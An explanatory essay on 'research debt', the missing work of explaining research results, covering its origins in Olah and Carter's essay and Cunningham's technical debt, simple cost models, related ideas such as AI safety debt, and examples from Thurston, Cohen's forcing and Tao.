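# Research debt and its application to AI alignment

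## What research debt means and where the idea came from

Research debt is the explaining and digesting that researchers leave undone when they publish results, and that later researchers must do for themselves. For example, a graduate student might spend three weeks reconstructing the idea behind a badly written proof, and everyone else who reads the paper has to do this kind of work too. Chris Olah and Shan Carter introduced the term in their essay *Research Debt* (2017), published in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. Olah wrote most of the text and Carter drew the illustrations.

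People working on AI alignment later adopted the term. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, rather than other goals that training happened to instil. *An alignment journal*, a 2026 plan for a dedicated journal, says the field's results appear in traditional journals, machine-learning conferences, workshops, and an informal literature of preprints, technical reports and forum posts. Forum posts spread fast, but according to the plan only the most popular reliably get deep expert review. The most important forums here are LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning and AI, and the more specialized AI Alignment Forum, which officially launched on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page.

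### The mountain and the loan

Olah and Carter compare reaching a research-level understanding of a topic to climbing a mountain. Newcomers struggle up through earlier work, learning techniques and gaining intuition, and at the top they add a stone of their own, which makes the mountain a little taller for the next climber. Their main example is mathematics, whose peaks are now so many and so steep that nobody can climb them all. They disagree with people who see this hardship as a sign of how much the field has achieved, or even as a rite of passage. They argue that really good tutorials, reviews and textbooks would work as staircases, and they call the climb without them "a mountain of debt". Calling the whole climb debt goes too far if taken literally, since some mathematics would stay hard under the best teacher alive, but their argument depends only on the weaker claim that a large part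 of the climb is avoidable.

The comparison with debt comes from programming. Ward Cunningham made it in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on software for managing portfolios of short-term securities. His team grew the product from a working prototype and rewrote parts of it many times as they learned. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds development if a rewrite soon pays it back. Without a rewrite, every minute that programmers spend on not-quite-right code counts as interest, and the debt can bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill. Cunningham added that, before this happens, too much immature code makes a program impossible to master, so each programmer specializes in a small part of it.

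Programmers came to call this technical debt, and many took it to mean careless code that somebody plans to clean up later. In a 2009 video, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham objected that he never favoured writing code poorly. He meant code that reflects the programmer's current, partial understanding as well as possible. Repaying the debt meant reworking the program until it looked "as if we had known what we were doing all along".

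Olah and Carter briefly describe technical debt as ways of writing software that are faster in the short run and problematic in the long run, which is closer to the interpretation Cunningham rejected. Their account of research is closer to what he meant. They call it extremely natural for young ideas to go through a stage of debt, and compare such ideas to early prototypes in engineering. The first paper on a new idea is usually an honest record of partial understanding, and a researcher who waited for the polished version might never publish. The harm starts when the author publishes the idea and then abandons it. As abandoned prototypes pile up, researchers, like Cunningham's programmers, find it harder to build on each other's work, and the field fragments.

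The essay adds that research debt is hard for people within a field to notice. Mediocre explanations are so common that people assume no one could do better, and they treat the rare superb one as a miracle.

### Four forms of debt

The essay lists four forms, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page quotes the list in full.

Poor exposition means that nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, so each reader has to struggle to understand it. A likely example in alignment is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when the true world lies outside every hypothesis it can consider. GreaterWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy*, an index of forum posts on explaining things, lists four introductions to the theory dated between January 2021 and September 2023, one of them a video series for beginners. It also lists a March 2022 job offer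 for someone to help communicate the theory, which suggests that its intended readers had trouble following it. Some of that trouble surely comes from the mathematics itself, though a list of titles doesn't show how much.

Undigested ideas are a deeper problem, because the idea itself is still rough. Olah and Carter hold that most ideas start this way and become radically easier once people find the right analogies and language for them. In vector calculus, for example, students usually meet several theorems that relate what happens inside a region to what happens on its boundary, each with its own formula. The language of differential forms turns them into cases of a single theorem. Lucy Keer, who left physics after her thesis, responded to the essay in June 2017 with *Research debt, double distilled* on her blog, Drossbucket. In the comments, she argued that students could learn a lot of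 this mathematics earlier if somebody digested it better, and pointed to a small book that teaches differential forms to second-year engineers.

Outsiders can't always tell these two forms apart. According to the essay, a few individuals often hold a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has shared, partly because a better way of thinking about an old result is hard to publish in the traditional way. To a newcomer, such an idea looks the same as one nobody has digested.

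The third form is bad abstractions and notation. Fields tend to get stuck with the first formalism developed, even when it is a poor one. In one of the essay's examples, physicists assign electrons a negative charge, so an object that gains electrons becomes negative, and conventional current runs opposite to the electrons that carry it. In another, π relates a circle's circumference to its diameter, although most formulas use the radius, so a full turn is 2π and a quarter turn is π/2 rather than a quarter of the constant. Each convention confuses every student for a few minutes. The essay's larger point is that notation is the "user interface" of research and shapes what people find easy to think.

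Noise, the last form, is having too many papers to filter or summarize easily. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, gives a sense of the scale. It started from about 350 papers on AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, and added some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read and summarized the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. Reading those at one paper a day would take about eight years, and the method undercounts blog posts.

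Olah and Carter think experts experience research debt mainly as noise. They trace the noise partly to bad explanation, because a reader often wants just one sentence about a paper but has to wrestle with the whole paper to get it. They also blame incentives. The simplest way for an author to reach the few people who are interested is to seek everybody's attention, and institutions reward researchers for being prolific.

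### Interpretive labour

Everything on the list fits the essay's definition of research debt, "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labour is the effort needed to get an idea from one mind to another, and either side can supply it. An explainer can present an idea so well that the audience never notices it was difficult, or can do the minimum and leave the audience to struggle. When one person explains to many, the effort of explaining stays the same, but each member of the audience must make the effort to understand separately. The essay also expresses this as a formula.

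The phrase "interpretive labor" comes from the anthropologist David Graeber (2012), who used it in *Dead Zones of the Imagination* for the constant work of imagining other people's points of view. He argued that when inequality is ultimately backed by the threat of force, those on top can skip this work and leave it to those below. For example, when something goes wrong in a restaurant kitchen, an angry boss blames the new employee and threatens to fire him. The workers, who can fire nobody, have to figure out what happened so that it does not happen again. Graeber's other example is the American situation comedy of the 1950s, with its jokes about how impossible it was to understand women. Nobody joked that women could not understand men, because women without an income of their own had little choice but to try.

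Olah and Carter cite Graeber's 2015 book *The Utopia of Rules*, in which he returned to the idea, and a blog post about it. Elizabeth Van Nostrand wrote the post, Aceso Under Glass' *Interpretive Labor* (2015), because she could find nothing about the concept online. Her definition covers both straining to understand someone and changing what you would naturally do to make it easier for the other person. In one of her examples, which describes research debt without using the term, either newcomers to a field have to absorb its jargon or the experts have to slow down and explain it. Another example is comments in computer code. She held that, with a few specific exceptions, the person with lower status does the work.

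The 2017 essay kept the trade-off but left out the politics. This makes the model simpler, but the politics would help explain why established researchers feel so little pressure to write clearly. Students have to learn the jargon even if professors choose not to define it.

In a 2018 correction, Van Nostrand wrote that she had failed to distinguish cases where interpretation closes the whole gap, such as an unfamiliar accent, from cases where a problem remains after everyone has understood correctly. Her example of the second kind was a bully who will keep bullying his victim even though the victim understands how he means to apologize. The distinction also applies to research, since a clear explanation of a false theorem helps readers understand the theorem but doesn't make it true.

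### Distillation as skilled work

Olah and Carter use the word distillation for the opposite of research debt, the work of reducing it. They argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea, and that this refinement can take as much effort and deep understanding as the original discovery. They therefore see distillation as more than polish added after the research is done. Explaining and thinking, in their view, are largely the same activity. A better abstraction or diagram helps its inventor as much as its readers, and a researcher who cannot explain an idea well often does not understand it as well as they could.

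If that is right, one person cannot clear the debt by writing a textbook, because nobody has the energy to rework every idea in a field from scratch. A field also cannot hand the job to less skilled writers from outside. The essay concludes that researchers have to do it themselves, and that distillers deserve recognition alongside theorists and experimentalists.

Almost nobody filled that role in 2017, and "Research Debt" considers why. Some researchers want their work to look difficult, or would rather not help competitors catch up. Olah and Carter accept that such motives exist but doubt that they drive most good researchers, though they allow that they may not be cynical enough. They also don't think that people dislike the work. Their main explanation is that it isn't in a researcher's interest to divert energy from getting results. Someone who wants to distill for a living finds no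 career path, few places to learn and few role models, because colleagues don't count the work as a real contribution. Olah and Carter were promoting a journal for such work and offer no measurements, but their account is plausible, and Keer recognized her own experience in it. She describes distillers as people who go over the same ground repeatedly and care little who reaches a result first, so they soon leave an environment that rewards only new results.

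However, she thought distillation would take less effort than the essay suggests. She called improving on current explanations "a very, very easy target", and suggested that anyone with half-decent notes on a badly explained topic could polish them and put them online. Distinguishing between the forms of debt resolves much of the apparent conflict with the claim that distillation is as hard as discovery. If someone already has a clear version of an idea in their head or their notes, writing it up may take only a few evenings. If nobody does, someone must first find one, and Olah and Carter's claim about skill is most convincing in that case.

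### How the term reached alignment

The essay drew little attention when a user posting as Elizabeth linked to it on LessWrong on 15 July 2018. GreaterWrong's index lists 28 points and two comments for the post. The essay gained a more permanent place in the introductory text for the site's "Distillation & Pedagogy" topic tag, which a user called Raemon last edited on 21 August 2020. The same text appears on the AI Alignment Forum. Most of it is quoted from the essay, including the four forms. The few sentences before the quotation give a motive, which is that a good intellectual pipeline has to make it easier for newcomers to learn existing ideas as well as to discover new ones.

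On 15 March 2022, a user called Lizka recommended the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Lizka (2022), in *Distillation and research debt*, shifted the emphasis from researchers to consequences. Lizka argued that research on which policies prevent the spread of disease may be useless unless policymakers understand it, and that new mathematics helps only if other people can follow it well enough to develop it further or, as the post adds in a parenthesis, to make progress on AI alignment. Lizka urged readers to notice research debt, write explanations of muddled concepts, and consider distillation as a career. On 4 April, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published "Call For Distillers" on LessWrong.

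Both the tag and Lizka's post define distillation more loosely than the 2017 essay did, as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. They don't require the idea itself to change, whereas the essay did. A brief summary therefore qualifies, and Lizka encouraged people to post summaries and book reviews. The posts under the tag range from a cheat sheet on AI risk to a 45-minute critical study of one research programme's claims and theorems. A count of alignment "distillations" can therefore include both an evening's work and months of work.

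### The other distillation

In machine learning, "distillation" also names a way of training models. This usage dates to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), two years before the essay, although related techniques existed earlier under names such as model compression. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis also from 2015, describes distillation as transferring the knowledge of a "cumbersome" model into a "convenient" one. The cumbersome model might be a large neural network that takes a lot of computation to run, and the convenient one a small network that learns to reproduce its behaviour.

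Safety researchers use this sense too. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* discusses training an initially weaker model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, as a possible way to keep the stronger model's abilities while removing misalignment. The test of success is how well the second model performs, and nobody has to understand what it learned. Research distillation is meant to help people understand, and it often makes the material longer because it adds examples and pictures.

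Alignment researchers both study neural networks and write explainers about them, so a title alone can leave it unclear which sense of "distillation" it uses. "Distillation Of DeepSeek-Prover V1.5", a post from October 2024, is a three-minute explainer tagged "Distillation & Pedagogy", but its title could easily refer to a smaller copy of that theorem-proving model.

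## What unexplained work costs, and how far it is a debt

The claim that missing explanations are expensive rests on a count of hours. Suppose a field has *N* researchers who all want to follow one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own work once, and *b* hours understanding the work of each of the other *N* − 1 people. Each researcher then spends

*a* + *b*(*N* − 1)

hours. Olah and Carter give this in a footnote, in the rounder form *a* + *bN*, and compare it to ideas in *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on managing software projects. Only the second term grows as people join. The field as a whole spends *N* times this amount, so its total grows roughly with the square of its size.

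### How large a field can get

If each researcher has *T* hours for explaining and understanding, and spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, the field can hold at most 1 + (*T* − *a*)/*b* people before its members start to fall behind. Olah and Carter put no numbers on this, so the ones here are only illustrative. With a budget of 500 hours, 10 for writing an explanation and 10 for understanding each colleague's, the limit is 50 people. If everyone spends 40 hours explaining instead, and this cuts the time to understand each colleague to 2.5 hours, the limit rises to 185. If the field stays at 50 people, each of them needs only 162.5 of the 500 hours and can use the rest for research.

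A field that outgrows its limit splits up. Olah and Carter describe specialization as a defence mechanism, in which people narrow their interests until they can keep up again. With the poorer explanations, 185 researchers would have to split into at least four groups, whose members could follow only the work of their own group. The harm depends on whether the groups need each other's results. The formula assumes that everyone wants to understand everyone else, which is untrue of any large science, so it fits best when *N* counts only people whose work depends on each other's.

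### One writer and a hundred readers

The formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but an author can partly choose how to trade one for the other. According to the essay, Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours altogether.

The total time spent writing and reading a result is smallest when one more hour of writing would save the readers exactly one hour between them. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a result has 100 readers, and that each needs 100/*e* hours to read it if the author spends *e* hours writing, so doubling the writing time halves the reading time. The total is then *e* + 10,000/*e* hours. If the author writes for 10 hours, each reader needs 10 hours, and the total is 1,010 hours. The total is smallest at *e* = 100, where each reader needs one hour and the total is 200 hours.

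The best writing time for *n* readers is 10√*n* hours, so four times as many readers justify only twice as much writing time. For one reader it is 10 hours, so the author who stopped after 10 hours wrote as if there were only one reader, or as if a reader's hour were worth a hundredth of one of the author's.

If the writer spends 100 hours instead of 10, the extra 90 hours save the readers 900. An author who counts only their own time won't spend the extra time, and will explain as little as reviewers let them. Reciprocity doesn't solve the problem either. In the 50-person field above, everyone saves time if everyone writes for 40 hours, but a researcher who does so alone spends 530 hours instead of 500, because the others' papers are as hard to read as before.

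The economists Dewatripont and Tirole make a more general version of this argument in *Modes of Communication* (2004). They treat communication as a joint project in which the sender and the receiver each bear the burden of their own effort. Each therefore tends to do less than would be best for the two together, even when they want the same outcome. An author's goodwill towards readers helps only if the author also takes into account the time readers spend. *AI Debt* (2026) applies similar reasoning to generative AI, arguing that people who save time by using it to produce documents often leave the checking and correcting to teachers, judges, reviewers and colleagues.

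### When it is right to leave a result unexplained

The result may not find 100 readers. Suppose it has only a 20% chance of still mattering when people might want to use it, and that otherwise nobody reads it. The expected total is then *e* + 0.2 × 10,000/*e* hours, and the effort that minimizes it drops from 100 hours to about 45.

| Hours of writing | Hours per reader | Hours for all 100 readers | Total if the result matters | Expected total at a 20% chance |
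|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 210 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 222 | 267 | 89 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 50 | 250 | 210 |

If the author writes for 45 hours and the result turns out to matter, its readers spend 122 hours more than they would have with the 100-hour version. Those extra hours are research debt, but the author was still right to take it on, so the best amount of debt is not zero. If the result has only a 1% chance of mattering, the best choice is the 10-hour version that looked careless before. Writing off a result means leaving it unexplained because people are unlikely to use it again, and for many results this is sensible. Some alignment researchers expect most of their field's current work to be discarded. If they are right, writing off much of it would be justified.

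An author could also publish the 10-hour version first and spend the other 90 hours only if the result proves useful. The expected total is then 10 + 0.2 × (90 + 100), or 48 hours, well below 89. This assumes that people can find out whether the result is useful without reading the rough version. If they can't, each early reader spends 10 hours on it even when the result turns out to be worthless, and about five such readers cancel the advantage of waiting. Waiting therefore works better for an algorithm that anyone can run and test than for a theory that people must understand before they can judge it.

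Delaying an explanation can also make it harder to write. Allman (2012), in *Managing Technical Debt*, observes that documentation gets harder the longer programmers put it off, because most people have to study their own year-old code to remember why they wrote it that way. The same is surely true of explaining many proofs.

### What the count of hours leaves out

The author could have spent the 90 hours on new results, but the calculation values them no more than anyone else's hours. If the author's time is worth four times as much as a reader's, the best amount of time for the author to spend falls from 100 hours to 50.

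Researchers who delay also risk a rival publishing first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured the effect of this pressure in structural biology. They used the Protein Data Bank, a repository of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, with objective quality measures for each structure. The structures with the most scientific potential attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which supports the view that racing causes it. In a 2024 version of the paper, Hill and Stein explain that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. In the published article, they estimate that improving these structures has cost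 $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. This estimate covers repeated experiments rather than poor explanation, but it shows how much work a field can end up redoing when the first team gains by hurrying and later teams pay for it.

Readers also differ in how much a better explanation helps them. A specialist may need an hour with any version of a paper, while a newcomer needs a week with a badly explained one. If only 25 of the 100 readers benefit from a better explanation, the best amount of time to spend on it again falls to 50 hours. A longer text may even slow the specialists down.

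The most doubtful assumption is that more time spent writing always helps. An author who hasn't digested an idea can spend another 90 hours on it and produce a longer paper that is just as confusing. A poor explanation can also make readers give up, whereas in the calculation they work harder until they understand. In the simplest model of Dewatripont and Tirole, the chance that the reader takes in the message is *xy*, the writer's effort multiplied by the reader's. If either makes no effort, nothing gets through, and the more one of them tries, the more reason the other has to try. This is compatible with Olah and Carter's trade-off, in which a reader can reach a fixed level of understanding with less work when the writer works more. But readers don't have to aim for a fixed level, and they get less from each hour spent on a bad paper. If even starting to read takes effort, communication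 can break down suddenly.

One of their examples is a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader who has only a minute, or who finds the proof unreadable, can only judge whether the author is someone who usually gets such proofs right. That may be enough for an editor deciding whether to accept the paper, but a colleague who wants to generalize the theorem probably needs to understand the proof.

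Counting reading hours can therefore badly understate the damage. If all 100 readers glance at the 10-hour version and decide not to read it, they spend almost no time on it, but the field loses the use of the result.

### Who borrows and who pays

Software engineers have worked out the comparison with debt in more detail than researchers have. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto from a workshop at the German computer-science centre Dagstuhl, defines the principal as what it would now cost to develop a better solution. The interest is the additional cost that a project incurs while the debt remains, for example through slower work and new defects. In an example from Fowler's *Technical Debt*, a programmer needs six days to add a feature to messy code, but would need four if the code were clean. The two extra days are interest. Cleaning up the code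 takes five days, which is the principal, so it is worthwhile only if the programmer expects to add at least three such features.

This part of the comparison fits well. In the illustration, the principal is the 90 hours needed to bring a 10-hour paper up to the 100-hour standard, and the interest is 9 hours per reader. A rewrite is worthwhile if more than ten people have yet to read the paper. The hours that earlier readers spent cannot be recovered. If 95 of the 100 readers have already struggled through it, a rewrite would save the last five only 45 hours in total, and the field should write off the debt even though the paper was a great success.

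Research debt is less like a loan when it comes to who repays it. A borrower normally has to repay a loan, on terms the lender has agreed to. With research debt, the author saves time and the readers lose it, without having agreed to this. Interest is also income for a bank, but the hours that readers lose benefit no one, apart from whatever the readers learn by struggling. Allman thinks that in software, too, perhaps the most pernicious difference is that the person who takes on the debt may not have to repay it. Many companies hand finished programs from their best programmers to lower-paid maintenance staff, and sometimes the users have to deal with the problems a shortcut causes, by which time the programmer who took it may have left.

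For an individual author, unexplained work is more like pollution than debt, because the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an externality. Borrowers who expect to repay have a reason to be careful, but polluters usually need a rule or a payment. Urging authors to think of the long run may therefore achieve little when somebody else will bear the long-run harm. The word "debt" fits better if the borrower is the whole field. A field that publishes quickly and explains little gets more results this year, but its own members work more slowly in later years.

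### When the bill comes due

An unexplained paper creates no extra work in a year when nobody reads it, whereas a bank loan accrues interest as time passes. The Dagstuhl definition of technical debt allows for this because it covers "actual or contingent" liabilities, and a contingent liability falls due only if some event occurs. According to Avgeriou and colleagues, interest on technical debt also stops once the debt becomes irrelevant, for instance because nobody works on the code any longer.

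The software consultant Steve Freeman, whom Allman cites, prefers to compare technical debt to an unhedged call option. The seller of such an option collects a fee now and promises to supply a share later at a fixed price, without owning one. If the share price stays low, the seller keeps the fee and owes nothing. If it soars, the loss has no upper limit. Unexplained research resembles the option more than an ordinary loan in one respect, because a badly explained result takes more effort from readers the more successful it is. Here too, though, the author saves the effort of explaining and readers do the extra work.

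Research debt can compound, as Allman says debt does in software, where maintenance gets slower as shortcuts accumulate. Readers of a paper that builds on three badly explained papers face the difficulties of all three along with its own. The principal also changes. It rises when the only people who understood an idea forget it or leave. It can also fall when a new concept makes an old result easy to explain, as differential forms did for the theorems of vector calculus. Delay therefore sometimes makes research debt easier to repay, which hardly ever happens with a bank loan.

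The strongest argument for writing off debt comes from McConnell (2007), in *Technical Debt*. When a company retires a software system, the system's technical debt disappears with it, whereas a financial debt remains even if the borrower stops using what the money bought. Near the end of a system's life, he argues, it becomes hard to justify anything except the quickest fix.

Research results have no such retirement date. A mathematician may need a forgotten lemma forty years later, so leaving a result unexplained for good is a bet that no one will need it. Allman describes a similar bet that failed. The University of California, Berkeley, planned to replace its email system, so its chief information officer decided against a million-dollar upgrade that would have been used for only 12 months. In November 2011, two disks failed in succession while usage was at a historic high, and the system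 went down. If it had lasted the year, the university would probably have saved the million dollars. Allman considers the decision a reasonable gamble by someone who knew he was gambling. Researchers who leave a result unexplained seldom choose so consciously.

Many researchers could not have chosen this debt consciously. Martin Fowler sorts technical debt by whether it was prudent or reckless, and deliberate or inadvertent. Prudent, inadvertent debt comes from people who did careful work and only afterwards saw how they should have done it. Allman notes that this kind doesn't map easily to finance. It is close to what Cunningham had in mind, and the first paper on a new idea usually creates it. Nobody is to blame for this debt, but readers still have to do extra work to understand the idea.

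McConnell excludes postponed features from technical debt because they require no interest payments. By the same test, an open problem isn't research debt, and neither is an unclear paper that nobody will ever need. Avgeriou and colleagues strongly caution against using "technical debt" for everything that harms a software project, because this has caused confusion and made the debt harder to manage. Earlier, in *On the limits of the technical debt metaphor*, Schmid (2013) acknowledged that the metaphor attracts attention and makes discussion easier, but thought it was sidetracking research to some extent.

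### Scientific debt and AI safety debt

Two newer terms resemble "research debt" but mean something else. Ernst, Awon and colleagues (2026), in *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software*, introduced "scientific debt" for assumptions, inaccuracies and poor scientific practices in research software that could make its results wrong. They searched nine long-lived projects, in fields from astronomy to climate modelling, for comments in which programmers admit that something needs more work. Keywords such as "TODO" turned up 39,697 candidates. One researcher spent about 150 hours reading them all and kept 28,680.

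Most of these comments concern ordinary problems with code and design. Scientific debt made up a smaller share, which was highest in the climate model CESM, at 14.43%. In one CESM comment, the programmers assume that new ice arrives at a surface with the same temperature as the surface, and remind themselves to check that this is consistent with the conservation of energy. In other comments, programmers note cases the program cannot handle, or calculations that may lack numerical precision. The search could find only problems that programmers had noticed and written down, so the percentages are of little use for estimating hidden errors.

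The team also interviewed 11 people who work on such software. They concluded that the pressure to produce scientific results creates the debt, and that the pressure to produce the next result leads people to put off fixing it. Olah and Carter blame much the same incentive for the lack of distillers. The problem gets worse when people leave, and one physicist said that his project had "lost our main font of knowledge" about how it reconstructed electrons. Ernst and colleagues still regard some debt as useful if a team takes it on to learn, and suggest that perhaps 8–15% of the code in a cutting-edge project is reasonable. This agrees with the argument that the best amount of debt isn't zero, but a percentage for code doesn't show how much is reasonable in papers.

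Scientific debt concerns whether a result is right, while research debt concerns whether people can understand it. If the assumption about ice is false, it is scientific debt even if the programmers document it clearly. A correct proof that nobody can follow has research debt but no scientific debt. Verification debt is the checking still to be done on a claim that other work relies on, and it is distinct from both. Programmers often mark a shortcut at the line where they took it, but authors hardly ever mark a paragraph as badly explained, so nobody could count research debt by searching for comments.

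Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between an AI system's current safety approach and the one it needs. The gaps build up when developers racing for new capabilities rely on safety measures that won't work for more advanced and less transparent models. They base the concept on technical debt but give four reasons why AI safety debt is harder to manage: capabilities and uses change unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, most of the harm falls on third parties, and adversaries or the AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps. They propose that developers keep a register of "debt cards" that connect each safety claim to its evidence and to the organization's decisions.

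Their paper argues a position and doesn't measure the debt. Its second reason also weakens the comparison with a loan, because a borrower can normally find out what they owe. If closing a gap depends on an unsolved problem, nobody knows how much work that will take or whether it can be done. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stays closer to ordinary software engineering. It reviews technical debts in AI systems, relates them to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities, and collects 34 guidelines for preventing, finding and reducing them.

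Much of the burden of AI safety debt, like that of research debt, falls on outsiders. But safety debt can harm them through a deployed system, while a poorly explained paper mostly wastes its readers' time. Writing off safety debt is also more dangerous. An unexplained paper takes up no one's time if everyone ignores it, but an ignored gap in a system that people are using can still injure someone. The two debts can overlap when developers choose a weaker safeguard because they don't understand the research on a better one. A good explanation of that research would then reduce both.

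## Producing, checking, explaining and absorbing a result

After somebody proves a theorem, somebody else may check the proof, specialists may come to understand it, and students may eventually learn it from textbooks. Years can pass between these steps, and many results never get past the second. Research debt is the work left undone at the later steps. Mathematics is useful for studying the steps separately because a result can be certainly true even though almost nobody understands it.

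### How Thurston emptied one field and filled another

The best-known account of the difference is *On proof and progress in mathematics*, by the geometer William Thurston (1994). He argued that mathematicians succeed if their work enables people "to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", not by filling a quota of theorems. Appel and Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which used a massive computer calculation, caused much controversy. Thurston thought this was mainly because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

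Thurston was also defending his own work. *Theoretical mathematics* (Jaffe and Quinn, 1993) had included him in its cautionary tales about mathematicians who claim results without publishing full proofs. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston often forget this context.

Thurston's first subject was foliations, which divide a space into infinitely thin layers. In the early 1970s he proved one major theorem after another, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians told him that they were giving or getting advice to stay away because he was using up its open problems. He thought the subject still had interesting questions and blamed his papers, which relied on background that few readers shared and contained cryptic remarks, such as that a certain invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He had also assumed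 that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn credit for theorems of their own.

Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, confirm that mathematicians left the field. They write that Thurston solved all the major open problems on foliations in four or five years, and that this eventually led to the disappearance of the foliation group at Orsay, near Paris. This suggests a simpler cause than bad exposition, since a field that has lost its major problems attracts fewer students however well its papers are written. But in the 1976 paper that supposedly ended the field, Thurston called for further work, because his method made it hard to picture the foliations he constructed. Mathematicians have recently returned to some of the problems that interested him.

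Thurston handled his next subject differently. He conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a very general kind splits into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, and he proved this for a large family of cases. Hardly anyone had the background to follow the proof, so he concentrated on writing it up. Every couple of months he sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and many seminars worked through them. Readers typically told him the notes were beautiful, but that the details of one section had just taken them three weeks. He was also slow to publish proofs of theorems he knew how to prove, which left other people something to discover. By 1994 the field was thriving, and in 2002 Grigory Perelman proved the full conjecture.

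Readers had to reconstruct much of Thurston's theory of surfaces themselves. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, a set of his notes reached Orsay in 1976 with definitions, pictures and statements of results, but no proofs. A seminar spent the following academic year working out the theory without him. Its members got stuck on one step, which they fully resolved only when he joined them for a session in the Swiss Alps in 1978. In 1979 they published a book that included a first course in hyperbolic geometry, a topic with very few reference books at the time. The book inspired many young geometers.

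Jaffe and Quinn judged Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces much more harshly. They complained that he never fully published the proof and that, for many researchers, his claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". They argued that a mathematician who takes full credit for an incompletely proved theorem can create a "dead area", because colleagues get little credit for filling in the details. Thurston and his critics therefore agree that researchers avoid a field when there is no credit left to gain in it, but they disagree about whether he had left any.

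Thurston explained more the second time, but he also left more theorems to others, and the second field had a great unsolved problem at its centre. Comparing the two episodes therefore can't show how much the better explanations contributed. The foliations case does support the narrower claim that a field can gain important, correct and published theorems while losing people who understand it. Two decades later, Thurston thought that few mathematicians understood nearly as much about foliations as people in the field had in its best years.

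### Chow's open exposition problem

Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method from set theory, in 1963, and it transformed the practice of the field. It had plenty of users and textbooks, but Chow (2007) wrote in *A beginner's guide to forcing* that it remained "totally mysterious" to the vast majority of mathematicians. He called explaining it an open exposition problem, by analogy with an open research problem. Solving one means making every step so clear and well motivated that students ideally feel they could have found the result themselves.

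Cohen used forcing on the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel had shown that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove the hypothesis, and Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either, provided the axioms are consistent. His plan, which is easy to state, was to take a small model of the axioms, a kind of miniature mathematical universe that lacks many sets of whole numbers, and add so many of the missing sets that the hypothesis fails.

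The hard part is to add the new sets without breaking any of the axioms. Cohen built them up from finite pieces of information and required them to be "generic". Roughly, if every finite piece can be extended to one that guarantees a property, then generic sets have that property. For example, any finite piece of information about two new sets can be extended to make them differ at some further number, so the two sets differ.

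Chow called genericity the weakest part of his own exposition because its definition "appears to come out of nowhere". Readers can check that the definition works, but he couldn't explain how anyone would have thought of it. He wrote that perhaps Cohen was simply a genius, or perhaps somebody will find an approach that makes it all clear.

Few theorems in any textbook would meet Chow's standard. How unclear a subject seems also depends on the reader and on what they read. *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022), an introduction with advice for people studying alone, suggests Chow's paper as a possible starting point and says that a brief 2014 book by Weaver "made everything clear" after a couple of readings. It also calls Cohen's own 1966 book highly readable, so some beginners may have struggled only because they started with the wrong text.

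### Tao's five goals

The mathematician Terence Tao separates the stages more systematically in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. He starts with a simple goal and revises it four times, each time pointing out that mathematicians could reach the goal and still not have what they wanted.

The first version of the goal is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. Taken literally, this rewards wrong solutions, and mathematicians have long received a steady stream of supposed proofs of famous conjectures by email. Tao therefore adds, in the second version, that somebody must verify the solutions. But a proof can be correct even if nobody understands it, including the people who prompted an AI system to write it. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated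 submissions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. The third version therefore requires authors to explain the result clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand it.

Even a readable proof may have no effect on anyone's work. In the fourth version, the community must also digest and accept the result, meaning that other mathematicians value it and build it into their own research. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they can't do this for the community.

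The last stage is canonicalization. Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results, and teach it as part of the standard theory. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. He said in the lecture that engineers and physicists won't dig through the latest research papers and want textbooks instead (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). He adds that AI systems succeed in mathematics because they learned from the same textbooks and mature theories.

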